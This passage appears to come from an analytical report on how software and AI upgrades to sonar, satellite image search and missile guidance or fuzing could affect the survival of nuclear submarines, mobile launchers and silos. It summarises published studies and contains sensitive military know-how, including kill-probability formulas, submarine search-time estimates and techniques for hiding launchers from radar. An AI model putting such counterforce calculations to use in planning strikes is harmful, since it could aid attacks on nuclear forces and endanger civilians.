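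Soviet behaviour offers some independent evidence of American tracking ability. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Navy pulled some of its best attack submarines off other missions to guard its missile submarines, which it would hardly have done if it had thought them safe. But Soviet fear does not show that the Americans could actually track the submarines, and the US Navy worked to encourage that fear. On at least three occasions in the 1980s it sent its entire attack submarine force to sea within days, partly to impress Moscow.

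### How the Soviet Union found out, and closed the window

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. His spy ring operated until 1985 and passed on material about American submarine operations, war plans and SOSUS. Cote supports the claim that the ring showed the Soviets how vulnerable their missile submarines were, which explained why they had begun guarding them so closely. This claim is narrower than the one in popular accounts, which often credit Walker with alerting Moscow that its submarines were too noisy.

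In 1965 Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the Navy, told a congressional committee that American submarines had a great acoustic advantage, which engineers had achieved by reducing noise in every piece of machinery. He added that there was "no real magic" in the technology and that the Soviets would be able to do the same. The Soviets could therefore have learned from open testimony that quietness mattered and how to achieve it. From Walker's material they could have learned how badly they were doing and how often Americans were following them, which was much harder to find out. The public evidence does not establish how much this hastened their quieting programme.

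The Soviets escaped part of the threat without making their submarines quieter. In 1973 they began deploying Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could fly 3,500 to nearly 5,000 miles. The Deltas could hit the United States from waters close to home, so they did not have to pass the SOSUS arrays and could shelter behind the rest of the Soviet fleet. Those shallow waters also lacked the deep sound channel. American experts had expected the Deltas to be quiet as well, and were surprised in 1976 to find that they were not.

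The first quiet Soviet submarine was the Victor III, an attack submarine first deployed in 1978. The US Navy did not realize how quiet it was until 1981. Low-frequency towed arrays could still detect it by the slow beat of its propeller blades, which suggests that the Soviets had already muffled the machinery. Milling machines bought from the Japanese company Toshiba then helped them make propellers with a weaker beat. By the mid-1980s they had combined these improvements in the Akula class, which could elude SOSUS.

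Narrowband analysis failed against the Akula because Soviet engineers had pushed its low-frequency tones below the level of its own broadband noise. A narrower filter does not help detect broadband noise, because it reduces the submarine's sound and the ocean's equally. One American participant recalled incidents in which "the entire Navy had to deploy" to find and follow a single submarine. But Soviet missile submarines stayed louder than the fleet's best attack submarines, partly because quieting required meticulous work at shipyards that the Soviet Navy did not control.

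The advantage from LOFAR therefore lasted about three decades, but that is a poor guide to how long a new software advantage would last, because the Soviets were slow to prioritize quieting and then had to build new submarines.

### Measured gains from new software on old hydrophones

By the mid-1990s the US Navy feared that it was losing its acoustic advantage. Experience at sea suggested that its sonars were performing below expectations, according to the National Academies' *Lessons of the Advanced Rapid COTS Insertion Process*. The Navy already planned a better sonar system, but the first ship would not have received it until about 2000. In 1996 it instead approved the Acoustic Rapid COTS (commercial off-the-shelf) Insertion programme, or ARCI, which was meant to keep the submarines' existing hydrophones and regularly replace the computers and software behind them. The first set went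 to sea in late 1997, and by 2004 more than 50 submarines had ARCI, including some missile submarines.

*Change in Submarine Sonar* (Johnson 2022) gives unusually concrete results for the programme's towed-array processing, comparing the old AN/BQQ-5 system with the 1998 and 2000 versions of the ARCI software.

| Average result per test | AN/BQQ-5 | ARCI, 1998 | ARCI, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who detected the target | 23% | 49% | 87% |
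| False alarms per run | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Time of detection | baseline | 9 minutes earlier | 27 minutes earlier |
| Time holding contact | baseline | 10 minutes longer | 25 minutes longer |

Detection nearly quadrupled while false alarms fell by about 40 percent, so operators had not simply become readier to raise the alarm. The ratio of the detection rate to false alarms rose from 0.23 for the old system to 1.5 for the 2000 version, making each alert about six and a half times stronger evidence of a submarine. The previous section assumed this kind of improvement for satellite images, and here it took about two years after the first installation. The tests used recorded tapes, so every system could be compared on the same sound, but real crews would also have had to steer the ship and sort through other contacts.

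Johnson also reports that 13 acoustic intelligence specialists recognised 76 percent of contacts, while 174 ordinary operators recognised 25 percent. If the two groups faced comparable contacts, a more skilled listener could have recognised most of those the ordinary operators missed. An algorithm that matched the specialists could therefore triple the recognition rate on an ordinary submarine. Better training could do the same, and is just as hard for a rival to see.

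Later gains are harder to find. In its report for the 2010 fiscal year, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, judged that the regular upgrades appeared to improve technical performance, but that the Navy had collected too little data to measure how much they helped crews do their jobs. Preliminary results for the 2007 software showed no measurable improvement over earlier versions. The sonar worked against older submarines in most environments, but it was ineffective against modern ones in some environments and performed poorly where there were many ships. Later gains may be hard to find because the first versions had already recovered most of what the old processing discarded, or because there were too few tests to measure them.

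The programme continued nonetheless, and the Navy extended ARCI's processing to its seabed surveillance network, according to *Commercial computer servers help Navy ply the ocean's depths for hostile submarines* (Keller, 2002). Military & Aerospace Electronics (2017) said a later upgrade promised "vast improvements in acoustic sensing" with the same sonar transducers. A rival would have missed all this by counting submarines, but would have learned the schedule, the general purpose and some of the weaknesses from the trade press and the Pentagon's annual test reports. American openness made these upgrades partly visible, and a more secretive navy could do the same work without leaving such a public record.

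The same approach has reached sonobuoys. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS defence pact, announced that they would use common AI algorithms on systems including the P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from one another's sonobuoys. The aircraft and the buoys would look no different. The three governments published no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the upgrade improves detection. One plausible benefit is that a crew could monitor more buoys at once, which matters when the limit is the operators' attention rather than the faintness of the sound.

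Some recent claims for AI go much further. In 2025 engineers at a Chinese helicopter research institute described an AI system that directs submarine hunts and found its target in about 95 percent of simulated searches. That figure depends heavily on the detection ranges and search area the engineers assumed. Coordinating aircraft and buoys well can make better use of each detection, but it cannot make a buoy detect a submarine out of range. The simulation is better evidence about hunting a submarine whose rough position is known than about finding one in the open ocean.

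### Why Stefanick expects missile submarines to stay hidden

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines will remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond, partly because better signal processing cannot fully make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas. Shipping has recently been raising noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, by about 10 dB a decade. Under spherical spreading, each 10 dB increase in noise cuts detection range by a factor of about three. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can change the transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB, as much as the whole gain in the worked example.

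Stefanick quotes Chinese naval researchers' estimates of how far away American equipment could detect slow Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a main exit to the Pacific. A SOSUS seabed array would detect them at 30 to 63 kilometres with narrowband processing, compared with 5 to 52 kilometres with broadband. An array towed by a ship would detect them at only one to six kilometres, even with narrowband processing. The strait is about 250 kilometres wide, so two to five ideally placed seabed arrays could span it. Such a barrier is feasible, though an enemy could jam it or cut its cables.

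Searching open water is far harder. If a submarine moves at random while a hunter searches, the chance of having found it after time t is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the time the hunter would need to sweep the whole area once. Reaching 95 percent takes about three times T, and 99 percent takes about 4.6 times T. Suppose that an attack submarine detects its target at six kilometres and searches at ten knots. It sweeps about 5,300 square kilometres a day. Fifty such submarines, roughly the entire American attack fleet, would need about 110 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding one submarine in ten million square kilometres.

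Software that doubled the detection range would halve this to about 55 days. Under spherical spreading, that would require a 6 dB gain, which is large but not absurd for a major improvement in processing. Even then, the hunters would need weeks to find a single submarine, and the others could launch in that time. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. Russian and Chinese ones use much smaller seas near home, so Stefanick relies on a different argument for them.

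The defender is also searching those waters. The longer an American submarine hunts there, the more likely it is to run into a seabed sensor, a patrol aircraft or a decoy that imitates a missile submarine. If the hunter finds its target once every 60 days on average, and the defender's sensors find the hunter once every 20 days, the hunter has a one in four chance of finding its target before it is found. The defender can improve its odds by adding sensors close to its own shore, where they are easier to install and maintain. It can also use active sonar freely, whereas a hunter that did so would reveal its position.

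Tracking programs must also link successive detections that could have come from one moving submarine. Stefanick points out that when false alarms become too dense for a given set of sensors, the program starts linking them into tracks of submarines that do not exist, and it can fail even with unlimited computing power. AI could postpone this by rejecting more false alarms at the sensor. Past that density, the remedy is better or more frequent sensing.

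The argument is strongest for a hunter that starts with no idea where the submarine is. As Stefanick acknowledges, a hunter waiting outside a port can skip the search, but must then be quieter or faster than its target to follow it. The Americans had that advantage over most Soviet missile submarines, and Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain it over Russia and China. The forecast also assumes that both sides' sensors and algorithms improve roughly in parallel. If one side pulled far ahead in AI, as Pimpale fears, its hunters might keep improving while the defender's seabed sensors stopped detecting them.

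Stefanick's forecast does not cover smaller fleets. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker would have to find only that boat at sea and could then strike the others in port. The attacker would still have to search much of the Atlantic unless it detected the submarine leaving its base in Scotland, where British warships and aircraft are best placed to look for anyone waiting.

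## Finding mobile missile launchers in images already being collected

On land, the closest parallel to better sonar processing is software that searches satellite images, including the many that analysts have no time to examine. A team at the University of Missouri published an unusually thorough test of such software in 2017. The software is old, but later researchers have kept most of its steps.

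### From photographs to a shortlist

A neural network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers tune to reduce its errors on labelled examples. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, trained one to recognise bases for missiles that shoot down aircraft. A typical base has four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command post, with roads between them. The bases in the test were less than about 250 metres across.

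The team had only 94 examples of Chinese bases outside the area it planned to search. For each base it added four pictures of land five kilometres away, to the north, south, east and west, as examples without a base. It then made thousands of altered copies of every picture by shifting it, flipping it, turning it in steps of five degrees and removing the colour, which turned the 94 examples into nearly 900,000. The copies train the network to give the same answer whichever way a base faces. The team also started from a network that had already learned to pick out visual features by training on 1.2 million everyday photographs.

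The search covered about 88,640 square kilometres of south-eastern China and went as follows:

1. The team divided the photographs, which had a resolution of one metre, into about 66,000 tiles. It then cut each tile into overlapping windows 256 metres square, each starting 64 metres from the last, so that any base would fall near the middle of some window. This made 19.7 million windows.
2. The network gave each window a score for how likely it was to contain a base. The team kept only windows that scored at least 99 percent, which left about 9,300.
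3. A second program grouped neighbouring detections into clusters. Because the windows overlap, a real base should set off several of them, while a chance resemblance may set off only one. This left about 2,100 candidates.
4. The program ranked the candidates by the combined strength of their detections.
5. A person looked at each candidate in turn and pressed a key to accept or reject it.

The candidates covered about 136 square kilometres, or 0.15 percent of the land searched. Satellites could not have detected the training, which took about a day on a single server with consumer graphics cards, or the scoring of the windows, which took about 13 hours.

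### How well the search did

Three groups looked for bases in the same region. One searched the photographs by eye, and the other two worked through the network's shortlist. F1, the usual measure of success in such tests, combines the share of real bases that a searcher found with the share of the searcher's reports that were correct, and is high only if both shares are high.

| Searchers | Method | Average time | F1 |
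|---|---|---|---|
| Three students, each with about 700 hours' experience of satellite images | By eye | 59.9 hours | 90.0% |
| Four novices | Shortlist | 42 minutes | 89.9% |
| Two people, each with at least 1,000 hours' experience | Shortlist | 43 minutes | 96.8% |

The novices spent a little over a second on each candidate. After adjusting for some areas with blurrier images that the network skipped, the researchers estimated that the search was 81 times faster. The 42 minutes count only human time, not the 13 hours of scoring. That delay hardly matters for finding a concrete base, but a mobile launcher would have moved by then.

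The region contained only 16 bases, so one person's mistakes moved the averages a lot. The best novices found 15 and the worst found 11. Everyone who used the shortlist missed the same base because it wasn't on the list, though students searching by eye could have noticed it. The network had scored it at 99.999 percent, but only one window had detected it, so the clustering program discarded it as a stray.

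The network's laboratory results also poorly predicted its performance on real terrain. In earlier tests, at the same 99 percent threshold, it had wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of pictures without a base. At that rate it would have raised about 315,000 false alarms over south-eastern China, but it flagged fewer than 9,300 windows in all. The laboratory figure came from a few hundred pictures of land near missile bases. The searchers could not have known before running the search that the error would be in their favour.

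### Looking for the parts as well as the whole

Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, searched the same region again with a newer network. It found all 16 bases and reduced the number of candidates from about 2,100 to 354. The satellite images were the same, so nearly all of this sixfold improvement over about three years came from software.

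That still left 338 false candidates. The researchers therefore trained separate networks to recognise launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of launch vehicles found at bases. They ran these only on the area around each candidate, using sharper images with a resolution of half a metre, and a small additional network combined the results. This step cut the false candidates to 39 and kept all 16 bases. A stricter setting cut them to 11 but missed one base.

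Combining different clues from one kind of sensor is a form of sensor fusion. A ring of roads that looks like a missile base is weak evidence of launchers, and so is a long vehicle, but the two together are much stronger evidence because few farms or factories have both.

The vehicle detector searched places where vehicles were likely to be, which is far easier than searching the whole country. In laboratory tests it wrongly flagged about 0.6 percent of pictures without a launch vehicle. At that error rate, running it over the entire region in windows 32 metres wide that overlap by half would raise about two million false alarms from about 346 million windows. Even if it did 34 times better in the field than in the laboratory, as the 2017 network did, about 60,000 would remain. Cannaday and colleagues similarly calculate that any detector that is 99 percent accurate will make about 88,000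 errors in 10,000 square kilometres.

### From a missile base to a single truck

Both Missouri studies looked for large, fixed structures. Li estimates that the DF-31 launcher measures 18 metres by 2.5, about a thousandth of the area of a base 250 metres across. At one-metre resolution it would fill about 45 pixels, and it has no ring of pads around it. Marcum and colleagues also found that vehicles were an unreliable sign of a base, because crews often drove them elsewhere or parked them under cover. A base with no visible vehicles might well still be in use.

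Curt Davis, who led the Missouri research centre, told SpaceNews in 2017 that finding North Korea's mobile launchers was "a harder problem" than finding fixed sites and took human skill. The launchers could hide in a cave, come out and fire.

Sharper images help with small targets. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (Pritt, 2020) used images with a resolution of 0.3 metres, in which a DF-31 launcher would be about 60 pixels long and eight wide. In an earlier contest on the same images, the winners had scored below 30 percent on a standard measure of how well a program finds and labels objects. Pritt, who works for Lockheed Martin, concentrated on a few kinds of object, including excavators. The first version of the detector found 89 percent of the excavators, and 81 percent of the objects it identified as excavators were excavators. Many of the mistakes were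 ground graders, which are also yellow and found on building sites. When Pritt retrained the network with graders as a separate category, the figures rose to 95 and 91 percent. Someone building a launcher detector could do the same with fuel tankers and logging trucks, given enough pictures of them. But these results come from images chosen because they contained labelled objects, and false alarms would be a much bigger problem in a search of a whole province.

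Newer tests on military vehicles are less encouraging. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 80 videos from drones and ground cameras in France and Norway. The vehicles included Soviet-designed tanks and self-propelled guns, sometimes behind trees or in snow. The best detector scored just under 30 percent on a measure like the one in Pritt's contest, and all of them did poorly on small objects seen from the air. The detectors only had to distinguish vehicles and people from everything else, not identify the type of vehicle.

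These detectors were trained on civilian pictures. Further training on civilian drone footage improved their results from the air, but the researchers conclude that military pictures are still essential. The test is therefore better evidence about detectors a state could download than about what the best-equipped intelligence agencies can do, since those agencies have had decades to collect pictures of launchers.

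### Radar images on unfamiliar ground

Radar is important to any launcher hunt because it works through cloud and darkness. In the usual procedure, which the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes, a program first picks out possible targets in a large radar image and then identifies each one. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested the second stage mainly on MSTAR, a public American collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The best networks now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99 percent of these images.

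Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of each MSTAR image, including the vehicle, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It had learned to recognise the ground as well as the vehicles, because the test images had the same background as the training images. Researchers had known about this weakness since 2004, so Shaya also checked whether a newer and larger collection had it.

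That collection has 40 kinds of civilian vehicle, recorded in several settings. Shaya trained a network on vehicles parked on sandstone and bare soil. It identified the vehicle in 96.8 percent of new pictures from those settings, but in only 22.8 percent of pictures from factories, towns and woodland. Hiding the background raised the latter figure to 30.8 percent. A network trained beforehand on about 180,000 radar images did worse, at 16.8 percent.

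Accuracy also fell when the radar looked down at an angle missing from the training pictures. It averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. The network did worst on vehicles that lacked training pictures at the viewing angle when most other vehicles had them. At the 45-degree gap, it identified only 9 percent of these vehicles and usually mistook them for one of the familiar ones. A military with pictures of ordinary trucks from many angles but only a few pictures of a new launcher might therefore mistake the launcher for a truck.

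Picking out one of 40 similar civilian vehicles is harder in some ways than picking out a launcher, which is longer than most trucks and has an unusual shape, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a real hunt. The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar ground probably will, and a defender can exploit it by moving launchers to places where nobody has photographed them. The gap also means that a state cannot fully trust its own test scores. An upgrade that reaches 97 percent on last year's images could fail on the day of a strike, which is a serious problem if the strike has to find every launcher.

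### Why finding a launcher once is not enough

Finding a launcher gives its position at one moment. To track it, the attacker must find it again in the next image and know that it is the same vehicle. The area to search grows quickly between images, as the revisit-gap calculation showed.

How long launchers stay lost matters as much as how often the attacker loses them. Suppose that an attacker is following twenty launchers, loses each one on average once every ten hours, and needs an hour to find it again. Each launcher is then under watch 10/11 of the time, or about 91 percent. If the losses are independent, the chance that all twenty are under watch at a given moment is

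(10/11)²⁰ ≈ 15%

If better software cut the search from an hour to six minutes, the figure would rise to 82 percent. With the same satellites, the attacker would lose launchers just as often but find them again sooner. Faster searching is probably the most valuable contribution image software could make to tracking.

Even 15 percent might be enough for an attacker who could choose when to strike, since moments when all twenty launchers were in view would come several times a day. But those moments would be short. If each launcher slipped away every ten hours, the attacker would lose one about every half hour, however good the software was at finding it again. The attacker's leaders would have to decide and fire in that time. They would also have to be right that none of the twenty was a decoy.

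### What launcher crews can do about it

Li showed in 2007 that driving around gives little protection if the attacker knows where the launchers are. In the 14 minutes of a submarine-launched missile's flight, a launcher moving at 20 km/h could reach so little road that two 100-kiloton warheads would cover all of it. At 40 km/h the attacker would need eight to sixteen, depending on road density. Li assumed that China would have twenty such launchers, so the attacker would need at most 320 warheads, and the United States had 1,632 of that type on its submarines. Even at 90 km/h, a difficult speed for a vehicle of over 50 tonnes, 1,600 would be enough. China has more launchers now, but by the same reasoning they still survive mainly by not being found.

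Li thought this was quite achievable. Radar that detects moving vehicles registers only movement towards or away from the satellite, so a truck moving straight across the radar's line of sight vanishes. Li calculated that if the truck keeps going in the same direction, it stays invisible for 36 to 100 seconds and covers 200 to 560 metres. The radar also loses the truck briefly on almost every turn, at the moment when it is moving across the line of sight. On an empty road the radar will pick it up again, but at a busy junction the truck will reappear among other traffic, and the radar cannot show which vehicle it was following.

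China could also put a launcher inside a box with flat sides that reflect radar away from the satellite. Li calculated that the Americans would need 50 satellites instead of 21 for the same coverage if the box cut the reflection to a fifth, and 200 if it cut the reflection to a fiftieth. Decoys would use up more of the radar's time. Li expected the contest to favour China because boxes are much cheaper than satellites.

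Part of that argument is dated, because the United States has since built a much larger satellite network. A truck driving across one satellite's view may be driving towards another satellite, so the trick at the junction is probably less reliable now, although more satellites do not help find a launcher inside a tunnel.

MacDonald simulated the hunt in more detail in *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT. The models covered networks of radar satellites, the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location, and the pattern of warheads needed to cover the area where it might be. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars, and countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat it. The countermeasures are now a stronger argument against tracking than the cost, since small satellites have become much cheaper to build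 and launch.

MacDonald, by then a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, went further in a seminar paper, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023). It argues that much of the writing on this subject implicitly assumes that crews will operate their launchers badly. The paper models several kinds of sensor working together, including radar satellites, and finds that simple changes in how crews operate would let mobile missiles survive today. Technical countermeasures, some of which states already use, could extend their survival into the near future. These conclusions depend on how competent the defender is.

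China seems to be taking the problem seriously. Satellite photographs in *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), show two drive-through tunnels about 350 metres long. Each could in theory hold a dozen launchers, though FAS thinks a smaller number with their support vehicles is more likely and says the tunnels' purpose is uncertain. If they are hiding places, an attacker who knows where they are can still target them. Hiding in tunnels works best when there are many more tunnels than launchers and the attacker cannot tell which ones are occupied.

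A launcher must also come out of hiding to fire. Li cites a report of a Chinese exercise in which the crew began preparing at 9:58 and launched at 10:25. If an attacker's missile takes 14 minutes to arrive, the attacker would have 13 minutes to photograph the launcher, recognise it and order a strike. Software might manage this, but human analysts with a queue of images would probably take too long. However, the exercise took place about two decades ago, and crews may be much quicker today.

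The United States has reason to study how to hide mobile launchers as well as how to find them, because its army and marines have new units in the Pacific that depend on truck-mounted missiles. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats the survival of these units against Chinese surveillance as an open question.

### Bracken's case that launchers will become easier to track

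Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects nearly the opposite of MacDonald. Bracken thinks no single sensor will be good enough but many together will be, including drone video, satellites, mobile phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and reports from insiders. AI would decide where to point the sensors, find targets in the data, and pass them on to the weapons. Contact with a target was occasional in the Cold War, when a satellite might pass over one day and an agent might report some weeks later. Bracken expects it to become frequent and hard for the target to notice.

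Bracken draws a comparison with the taxi company Uber, which built its service by combining an existing phone network, digital maps and payment system. Unlike Uber's drivers, launcher crews do not want to be found. The report gives reasons to expect better tracking but no measured rate of success at finding hidden launchers.

Its strongest point is that the sources are so varied. The countermeasures in Li's paper, such as rows of trees, work against radar but don't stop a soldier's phone or a disloyal mechanic from revealing a launcher's location. A foreign hacker might also be able to track launchers through a state's own roadside security cameras. A well-run missile force can ban phones and keep its communications off public networks, but Bracken doubts that every nuclear power is so careful, and thinks that Pakistan and North Korea have been slow to see how exposed their small forces are.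 Bracken and MacDonald may therefore disagree largely because they have different countries' launchers in mind.

They also disagree, in effect, about whether the launchers will be on the road. Bracken points out that no country has ever sent out its whole mobile force. Doing so in a crisis would look like preparation for war and might provoke the attack the launchers were supposed to survive. If leaders hesitate for that reason, many launchers will still be in their garages when the missiles arrive, and the attacker will hardly need to search. Li advises moving a few launchers at a time in peacetime, without their warheads. This would not cause the same alarm, but it would protect only the launchers that had moved.

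Bracken predicts that much of this arms race will stay "hidden in algorithms, data centers, and computers", because a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what work is done inside. Spies and hackers could still find out, and sometimes the press does. Reuters' *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* (2018) reported that the United States was spending more on secret research into using AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The few public details were in jargon-filled budget documents, and officials told Reuters that several classified programmes were under way. North Korea could learn from this report that the Americans were trying to track its launchers, but not how many trucks the software mistook for launchers, which it would need to know to judge whether its own were still safe.

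## Accuracy, fuzing and retargeting upgrades inside deployed missiles

Silos, unlike mobile launchers, cannot move, so their survival depends on how close a warhead can explode. Better software or a small new component in the attacking missile can greatly reduce that distance without adding any launchers for a treaty to count.

### Why accuracy matters more than yield

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which an explosion would still destroy the target. It grows with the warhead's yield and shrinks as the silo gets stronger. *Notes on Firing Theory*, a text from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the chance that a single warhead destroys its target:

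P = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

The formula assumes that the warhead arrives and explodes, and that warheads scatter equally in every direction. It becomes an approximation when they scatter much more along the flight path than across it.

With a lethal radius of 200 metres and a CEP of 200 metres, the warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the silo. If the CEP falls to 100 metres, the exponent rises from one to four and the chance to about 94%. Doubling the lethal radius would have the same effect, because only the ratio of the two distances matters. But lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of yield, so doubling it takes about eight times the yield. Halving the CEP of a 100-kiloton warhead is therefore about as effective as replacing it with an 800-kiloton warhead. With enough accuracy, an attacker may not need a nuclear weapon at all. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality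 of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, calculates how close a conventional warhead would have to explode to destroy a silo.

The formula agrees well with a more detailed model from the Cold War. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) estimated that a Soviet attack with 1.5-megaton warheads would destroy about 40% of American silos with a CEP of about 460 metres, about 55% with 370 metres, and more than 90% with 180 metres. The model assumed that the Soviets aimed two warheads at each silo and that each had a 75% chance of working, so at least one would work 94% of the time. It also assumed that only one would explode, because the first blast would wreck the other warhead, an effect known as fratricide. Fitting the formula to the 370-metre result gives a lethal radius of about 410 metres, and with that radius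 the formula gives 40% and 91% for the other two.

### New guidance software for Minuteman III

Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, carried three warheads in the 1970s. It steers only during the first minutes of flight, while its engines burn and its last stage releases the warheads, which then coast. Gyroscopes track which way the missile is pointing, accelerometers measure changes in its speed, and a computer adds up these changes to work out its position and velocity. An error of one centimetre per second in a warhead's speed at release moves its point of impact by about 60 metres at a range of 10,000 kilometres.

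Software can reduce errors that repeat from flight to flight. If engineers know that an accelerometer always reads slightly high, the missile's computer can subtract the difference. Accelerometers also can't sense gravity, so the computer calculates it from a model of the Earth, and a better gravity map makes every flight more accurate. Software cannot remove errors that vary randomly between flights. Reducing those would take better instruments.

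In early 1978 the Department of Defense told Congress that it would install "guidance improvement software" in all Minuteman III missiles during that fiscal year. The software, together with better data on the Earth's shape and gravity, would "materially improve" their accuracy, while the silos, missiles and warheads would stay the same.

The size of the gain is harder to establish. The Congressional Budget Office gave Minuteman III a CEP of 700 feet (about 210 metres), with no earlier figure for comparison. It took the number from a magazine article published in 1974, four years before the software came out. The number may have been a forecast, or the missile may already have been that accurate.

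If the lethal radius of the Soviet warhead is scaled down to Minuteman III's 170 kilotons, it comes to about 200 metres against a silo of the same strength. The formula then gives each arriving warhead about a 46% chance of destroying the silo at a CEP of 210 metres, and about a 27% chance at 300 metres. If the CEP was 300 metres before the software change, that change alone would have raised the force's power against silos by about 70%.

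The Air Force was also preparing a new warhead, the Mk-12A, with about twice the yield and a slightly smaller CEP. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that 550 Minuteman III missiles with improved accuracy could destroy about 43% of the Soviet land-based missile force, and 64% if all of them carried the Mk-12A, with no change in the number of launchers a Soviet analyst would count.

Software can also make a missile less accurate without any outward sign. Starting in 1999, the Air Force spent $2.4 billion replacing the guidance computers and software of the whole Minuteman III force while keeping the old gyroscope platforms, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Twentieth Air Force, Northrop Grumman, SMC celebrate Minuteman III completion*. The first seven test flights were less accurate than the Air Force expected. Investigators traced the problem to the software, according to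 DOT&E's *Minuteman III Guidance and Propulsion Replacement Programs*. In some calculations the computer cut off digits it should have rounded, and another error slightly changed the speed of the warheads as the missile released them.

Programmers corrected the code, and four later flights suggested that the missiles no longer consistently overshot or undershot. DOT&E thought the Air Force had been lucky to notice the errors, because they happened to add up on the test route from California to Kwajalein in the Pacific. On other routes they might only have widened the scatter. Without flight tests, which a rival can watch, the Air Force might have fought a war with missiles less accurate than it believed.

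### The W76-1 warhead's new fuze

The best-documented recent upgrade of this kind is the US refurbishment of the W76, a 100-kiloton warhead for submarine-launched Trident missiles. The Navy began receiving the refurbished version, the W76-1, in 2009. The government described the work as extending the warhead's life, but Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) argue in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* that a new fuze had roughly tripled the missiles' killing power. The fuze, which includes a radar, is hardware rather than software, but it is hidden inside the tip of the cone-shaped body that carries the warhead.

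The new fuze makes use of the fact that a warhead can destroy a silo without landing next to it. A 100-kiloton explosion anywhere inside a dome-shaped space over the silo puts at least 10,000 pounds per square inch (psi) of pressure on it. The old fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead flying slightly too far could pass through the dome and explode beyond it.

The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude 60 to 80 kilometres up, before the air has slowed it much. If the warhead is higher than planned, it will overshoot, so the fuze detonates it earlier, while it is still inside the dome. The fuze cannot correct for a warhead that is going to land well short, because that warhead would hit the ground before reaching the dome. The Navy can reduce this problem by aiming about one CEP beyond the silo, so that many warheads that would have fallen short pass over the target instead.

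Trident's CEP is about 100 metres, and a W76 detonated on the ground has about the same lethal radius against the strongest silos, so the old fuze gave a kill probability of about 50%. Kristensen and colleagues estimate 86% with the new fuze, which changed neither the missile's accuracy nor the warhead's yield. According to the kill-probability formula, the Navy would otherwise have had to cut the CEP to about 60 metres or raise the yield to nearly 500 kilotons.

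The article reports that all American submarine warheads could threaten hardened targets by 2017, up from about 20 percent a decade earlier. Russia then had 136 silo-based missiles. The United States could aim two W76-1 warheads at each and use just over half of the 506 it had deployed, leaving its larger warheads for deeply buried command posts.

### Replies to the estimate

The U.S. government denied that the warhead had gained new military capabilities, which the Obama administration had promised not to develop. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds American warheads, maintained this position. Britain, which uses a similar fuze, said that the old fuze was becoming obsolete and that the warhead's destructive power had not changed.

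Both statements can be true if "capability" and "destructive power" refer to the explosion itself. But in its budget documents for 2016, the Pentagon credited the fuze with adding "an efficient hard target kill capability" to submarine-launched missiles. This is strong evidence for the article's main claim, though not for the exact figure of 86%.

The claimed threefold gain depends on silo strength. Against a silo that can withstand 10,000 psi, one new warhead does about as well as three old ones. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that most other hardened targets can withstand only about 2,000 psi. Against these, a warhead with the old fuze had an 83% chance of success, and one with the new fuze has about 99%. Two old warheads would have reached 97%, so the upgrade saves about one warhead per target rather than two. The article reports that the American military assumes the higher strength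 for Russian silos, which outsiders cannot check.

The 86% also seems to apply only to warheads that arrive and work. If one in ten failed, the figure would fall to 77%.

Kristensen and colleagues concede that Russian officers would already have expected to lose their silos to American land-based missiles, but American submarines can now destroy those silos from much closer. They put Russia's warning time at 15 minutes or less, about half that of the United States, because Russia relied on ground radars that cannot see over the horizon. Russian leaders would have less time to decide whether to launch before the silos were hit.

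The Air Force has also been developing a new fuze for Minuteman III. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that a fuze like the W76-1's would make these missiles about as effective against silos as the MX, a highly accurate missile that the United States retired in 2005. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *LGM-30 Minuteman III* reports that flight tests of the replacement fuze began in February 2019, with the last of four planned for 2024. It does not specify whether the fuze varies its burst height as the W76-1's does.

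### Faster retargeting

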